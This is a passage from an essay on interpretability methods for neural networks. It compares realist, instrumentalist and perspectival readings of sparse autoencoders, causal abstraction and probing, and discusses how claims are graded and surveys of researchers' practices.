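Some researchers have worked on both sides of the supposed divide. Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg helped write this case for SAEs as sources of hypotheses, and a year later they published the theory of atomic features, which gives conditions under which a dictionary's entries are unique. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because an SAE might both recover some real units and suggest useful hypotheses, and the two claims need different evidence.

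| | If the SAE is a search for true units | If the SAE suggests hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Two random seeds give different entries | Evidence that some entries are products of the training run | A reason to run it several times and collect more candidates |
| An entry has no effect when researchers remove it | Evidence that the network does not use it | Irrelevant to a claim about speeches |
| An entry fails to predict anything in new text | No objection by itself | The hypothesis fails |

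A realist might again use the no-miracles argument, saying that an SAE would be unlikely to suggest good hypotheses unless the model it was trained on represented the relevant concepts. The work of Heap and colleagues weakens this argument. Their SAEs produced describable entries even for networks with random weights, because the text itself has regularities. An SAE could therefore find a real pattern in speeches that the underlying model had never learned.

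Peng and colleagues also propose using SAEs to discover unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs. Which concepts bias the outputs is a question about the model, so it is one that a realist would ask.

The sparse shift autoencoder, a kind of SAE described by Joshi and colleagues, suits the perspectival view. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. A theorem guarantees that it recovers the concepts, apart from their order and scale, if they vary enough across the pairs. If sentiment and topic always change together, it recovers a mixture of the two. Joshi and colleagues infer that what researchers can identify depends on the interactions available to them. They compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one that looks and weighs the same, which only someone with a magnet can do.

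Drawing on the example, Joshi and colleagues prefer to say that a method recovers structure that stays the same across every equally good solution, rather than the world's true factors. But a realist will point out that one filing was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet near it. Similarly, a model might treat sentiment and topic separately even if a researcher's texts never vary them separately. The example shows that what researchers can discover depends on the available tools, but not that what is correct depends on them.

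### Two readings of causal abstraction

Causal abstraction looks like a realist's theory because it defines when a network implements an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues ask when an algorithm that people can follow is a faithful interpretation of a network's low-level details, and they want to rule out "just-so" stories unrelated to the network's workings. They add that researchers can measure and change a network's parts with perfect precision, so claims about its structure should meet the highest standard of falsification.

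The same introduction also supports a perspectival reading. Geiger and colleagues compare networks to the weather and the economy, which people understand by grouping huge numbers of small variables into a few large ones. They present causal abstraction as a way to analyse one system at several levels of detail. They say that a complete description in weights and activations is already a causal explanation, but one that people can't follow. The search for a higher-level algorithm therefore starts from people's need for an explanation they can understand.

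Their mathematics shows how the readings fit together. An exact abstraction of the kind they call constructive can be broken into three operations. *Marginalisation* leaves out variables, *variable merge* combines several variables into one, and *value merge* treats several values of a variable as the same.

An idealised network that first computes *x* + *y* and then adds *z* can be described more simply in two ways. One description leaves out the intermediate sum, so the network just "adds three numbers". The other merges values and tracks only whether each number or sum is odd or even. For the earlier swap of the intermediate sum from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), the detailed description predicts 12 and the odd-or-even description predicts an even number. For the swap from (7, 5, 4), they predict 15 and an odd number. Both descriptions are correct, and which is worth using depends on a person's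 interests.

A realist can accept all of these descriptions, since each follows from the detailed one. Causal abstraction allows many levels of description, but it also excludes some descriptions regardless of anyone's interests. For example, "It adds *y* and *z* first" predicts 10 for the second swap, so it is false of this network at the level where it makes that prediction.

The theory does not guarantee a single algorithm at each level. The "not both" and "only one" algorithms both passed their interchange tests on the same small network, and neither is a coarser version of the other. The definition may justify the claim that the network implements a given algorithm, but calling it the network's unique algorithm at that level needs a further argument that no rival passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi differ from the pluralists over this uniqueness claim, which the definition does not address.

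The range of methods the theory covers is another problem for the matching hypothesis. Earlier versions required each high-level variable to have its own separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to features that share neurons, as the entries of an SAE do. They also treat LIME as an approximate abstraction with only two variables, the input and the output. If a single theory covers both LIME, the standard example of an instrumental method, and the supposedly realist methods, a method's formal content can't determine which view it matches.

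### Methods as choices of queries, explanations and error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar comparison. It defines an interpretability task by a distribution of queries (μ), a set of admissible explanations (*E*) and a measure of error (*D*), and Méloux and colleagues use this definition to describe seven kinds of method. The table gives simplified versions of six of them and adds a row for SAEs, which the paper leaves out. The SAE row is based on the usual training objective.

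| Method | Admissible explanations (*E*) | Typical query (drawn from μ) | Error (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance benchmark | A single score | How well does the network do on these inputs? | Difference in expected performance |
| Probing | Linear or other simple classifiers | Which property goes with these activations? | Classification error |
| Feature attribution | Scores for parts of the input that add up to an output | What would the network output for a nearby input? | Difference between the two outputs |
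| Concept-based methods | Maps from activations to named concepts | How sensitive is the output to this concept? | Difference between predicted and actual sensitivity |
| Circuit discovery | Subsets of components and connections | What is the output when everything outside the subset is ablated? | Difference between the output distributions |
| Causal abstraction | Algorithms aligned with parts of the network | What is the output after an interchange intervention? | Share of wrong predictions |
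| SAE (added) | Dictionaries of a given size and design | What are the activations on this text? | Reconstruction error, with a penalty or limit on active entries |

Familiar scores are special cases of the expected error *L*. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is exactly 1 − *L* when μ gives every interchange intervention the same probability and *D* counts wrong predictions. The hypothesis that the state at L holds *x* + *z* correctly predicted the result of one of two equally likely swaps, so its expected error was 0.5 and its accuracy was 50%.

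None of the columns contains a philosophical view. A realist, an instrumentalist and a perspectivist could choose the same circuit task, get the same score, and disagree only about whether that task has a special status. The framework also treats every explanation as a surrogate model, so a circuit counts as a surrogate built from the network's own parts. This makes circuits more similar to LIME than the matching hypothesis suggests.

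A realist can reply that being built from the network's own parts makes an important difference. A circuit or an aligned algorithm can be explanatorily faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, but a benchmark score or a surrogate that links income and debt directly to a decision can't, because it has no internal steps. This reply is right, and it supports part of the matching hypothesis. The choice of *E* limits how much a realist can claim from a method, because an explanation with no intermediate steps can't reveal the network's. It places no such limit on an instrumentalist, who can use a circuit as easily as a heat map.

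The definition also helps identify a common mistake, in which the measured quantity is not the one the claim is about. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this from estimation error. For example, someone who takes a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment is answering a query that the probe's μ does not include.

### Grading the claims instead

If the problem is how well the evidence supports the claims, classifying claims may be more useful than classifying philosophical views. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, does something like this. For each method, it discusses the method's assumptions about a model's internals, the claims the method supports and the strength of those claims.

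Joshi and colleagues use a three-level scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observational claims concern which things occur together, interventional claims concern what happens when someone changes something, and counterfactual claims concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the scale with a chatbot's refusals. A jailbreak, in the last row, is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

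| Grade | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do activations in this layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism |
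| Counterfactual | After a successful jailbreak, what change in the activations would have caused a refusal? | That change would have worked on that prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

These grades group the methods differently from the matching hypothesis. Probes and SAEs both begin with observational evidence, and steering and circuit discovery are both interventional, but the hypothesis assigns the methods in each pair to different views. The grades also predict a failure that the philosophical views do not. A probe that provides only observational evidence may detect a concept accurately, but steering along its direction may not reliably change the model's behaviour.

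But the grades do not sort methods cleanly either, because one method can support claims of more than one grade. An SAE's labels rest on observational evidence until someone amplifies an entry and measures the effect. Papers also disagree about how to classify attribution. Joshi and colleagues call it observational because it doesn't intervene on the process that generates the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists its queries as counterfactual because they concern what the network would output for a different input. LIME runs the network on altered inputs, and Joshi and colleagues count changing a prompt as an intervention. The disagreement seems to be about which system the explanation is for. When LIME changes Ana's income on the form, it intervenes on the bank's network but not on Ana's finances.

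Joshi and colleagues may also set the bar for counterfactual claims too high. In one example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have answered if layer 5 had held the activations from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that copying the activations is not enough, because a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed. But the network's own computation is such a model. An engineer can rerun the prompt with the same weights, copy in the other activations and read off the answer. Their objection does hold for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have answered if it had represented the tower as being in Rome, because someone first has to know which activations encode that.

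A claim's grade doesn't show whether its explanation is the only one that fits the evidence. In the network with nodes A and B, an intervention can show that A influences the output without ruling out B. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the evidence is compatible with several explanations. Realists and their opponents can all make claims of any grade, so they differ on this second question instead. The kind of claim is a better guide than the philosophical view for choosing a test or predicting when a result will fail, but it doesn't settle whether one explanation is correct.

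### Whether a view predicts how people judge and report results

A weaker hypothesis is that a person's view predicts how they judge and report results, whatever method they use. The same probe can illustrate this. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict sentiment from each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews, and did the same on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained network did better than chance at every layer. Their advantage over probes on the random copies grew in later layers but was not statistically significant at any layer. In a similar test with parts of speech, the trained network beat the random copies only in its middle layers.

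Someone who wants to sort reviews could report that every layer is useful, while someone who wants to know what BERT learned would have to report that the test found no clear evidence at any layer. The claim determines which comparison is appropriate, even though this looks like a disagreement between an instrumentalist and a realist. A realist who wanted to sort reviews would also compare the probe with guessing, and instrumentalists sometimes need a null model too. A philosophical view can still influence the choice of comparison indirectly, by making some claims seem more worth pursuing than others.

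Using language models as graders, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. They counted "predicts" as observational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as the strongest kind of claim. For 99 of the 185 claims with a valid score, the wording could suggest more than the method had established. Such claims made up an average of 64% of those in the 16 papers on circuit discovery and 35% in the seven on practical applications.

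The weaker hypothesis predicts this difference if people who study circuits lean towards realism and people who build applications lean towards instrumentalism. However, the study did not record anyone's philosophical views, and seven applied papers are too few for a reliable average. The scoring also partly builds in the result, because it treats words that sound realist as strong claims. An author who writes "the circuit" may mean only the circuit described in that paper. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified claims that depended only on such conventional phrases, the overall rate fell from 53.5% to 47%. Strong wording can also accompany strong evidence. They mention a paper that claims to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated its findings.

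A direct test would be to ask researchers about their views and then give them all the same result, such as two circuits that fit equally well. The weaker hypothesis predicts that realists would more often look for an experiment to decide between the circuits, and that instrumentalists would more often stop once either circuit served their purpose. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment or surveyed interpretability researchers on whether they are realists, instrumentalists or perspectivists.

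Existing surveys cover other questions. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) collected 138 responses about the impact of interpretability research from researchers and practitioners in language technology, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gathers the perspectives of its many authors but warns that these are not necessarily the views of any one author.

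Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explainability methods, mostly attribution methods. When asked why they had picked a method, 18 mentioned that it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and 10 that it had rigorous research behind it (they could give more than one reason). Only four had evaluated their explanations with a user study, and eight had either not checked faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Still, people who hold any of the three views, or who have never considered the question, could choose a method because it is popular or easy to use.
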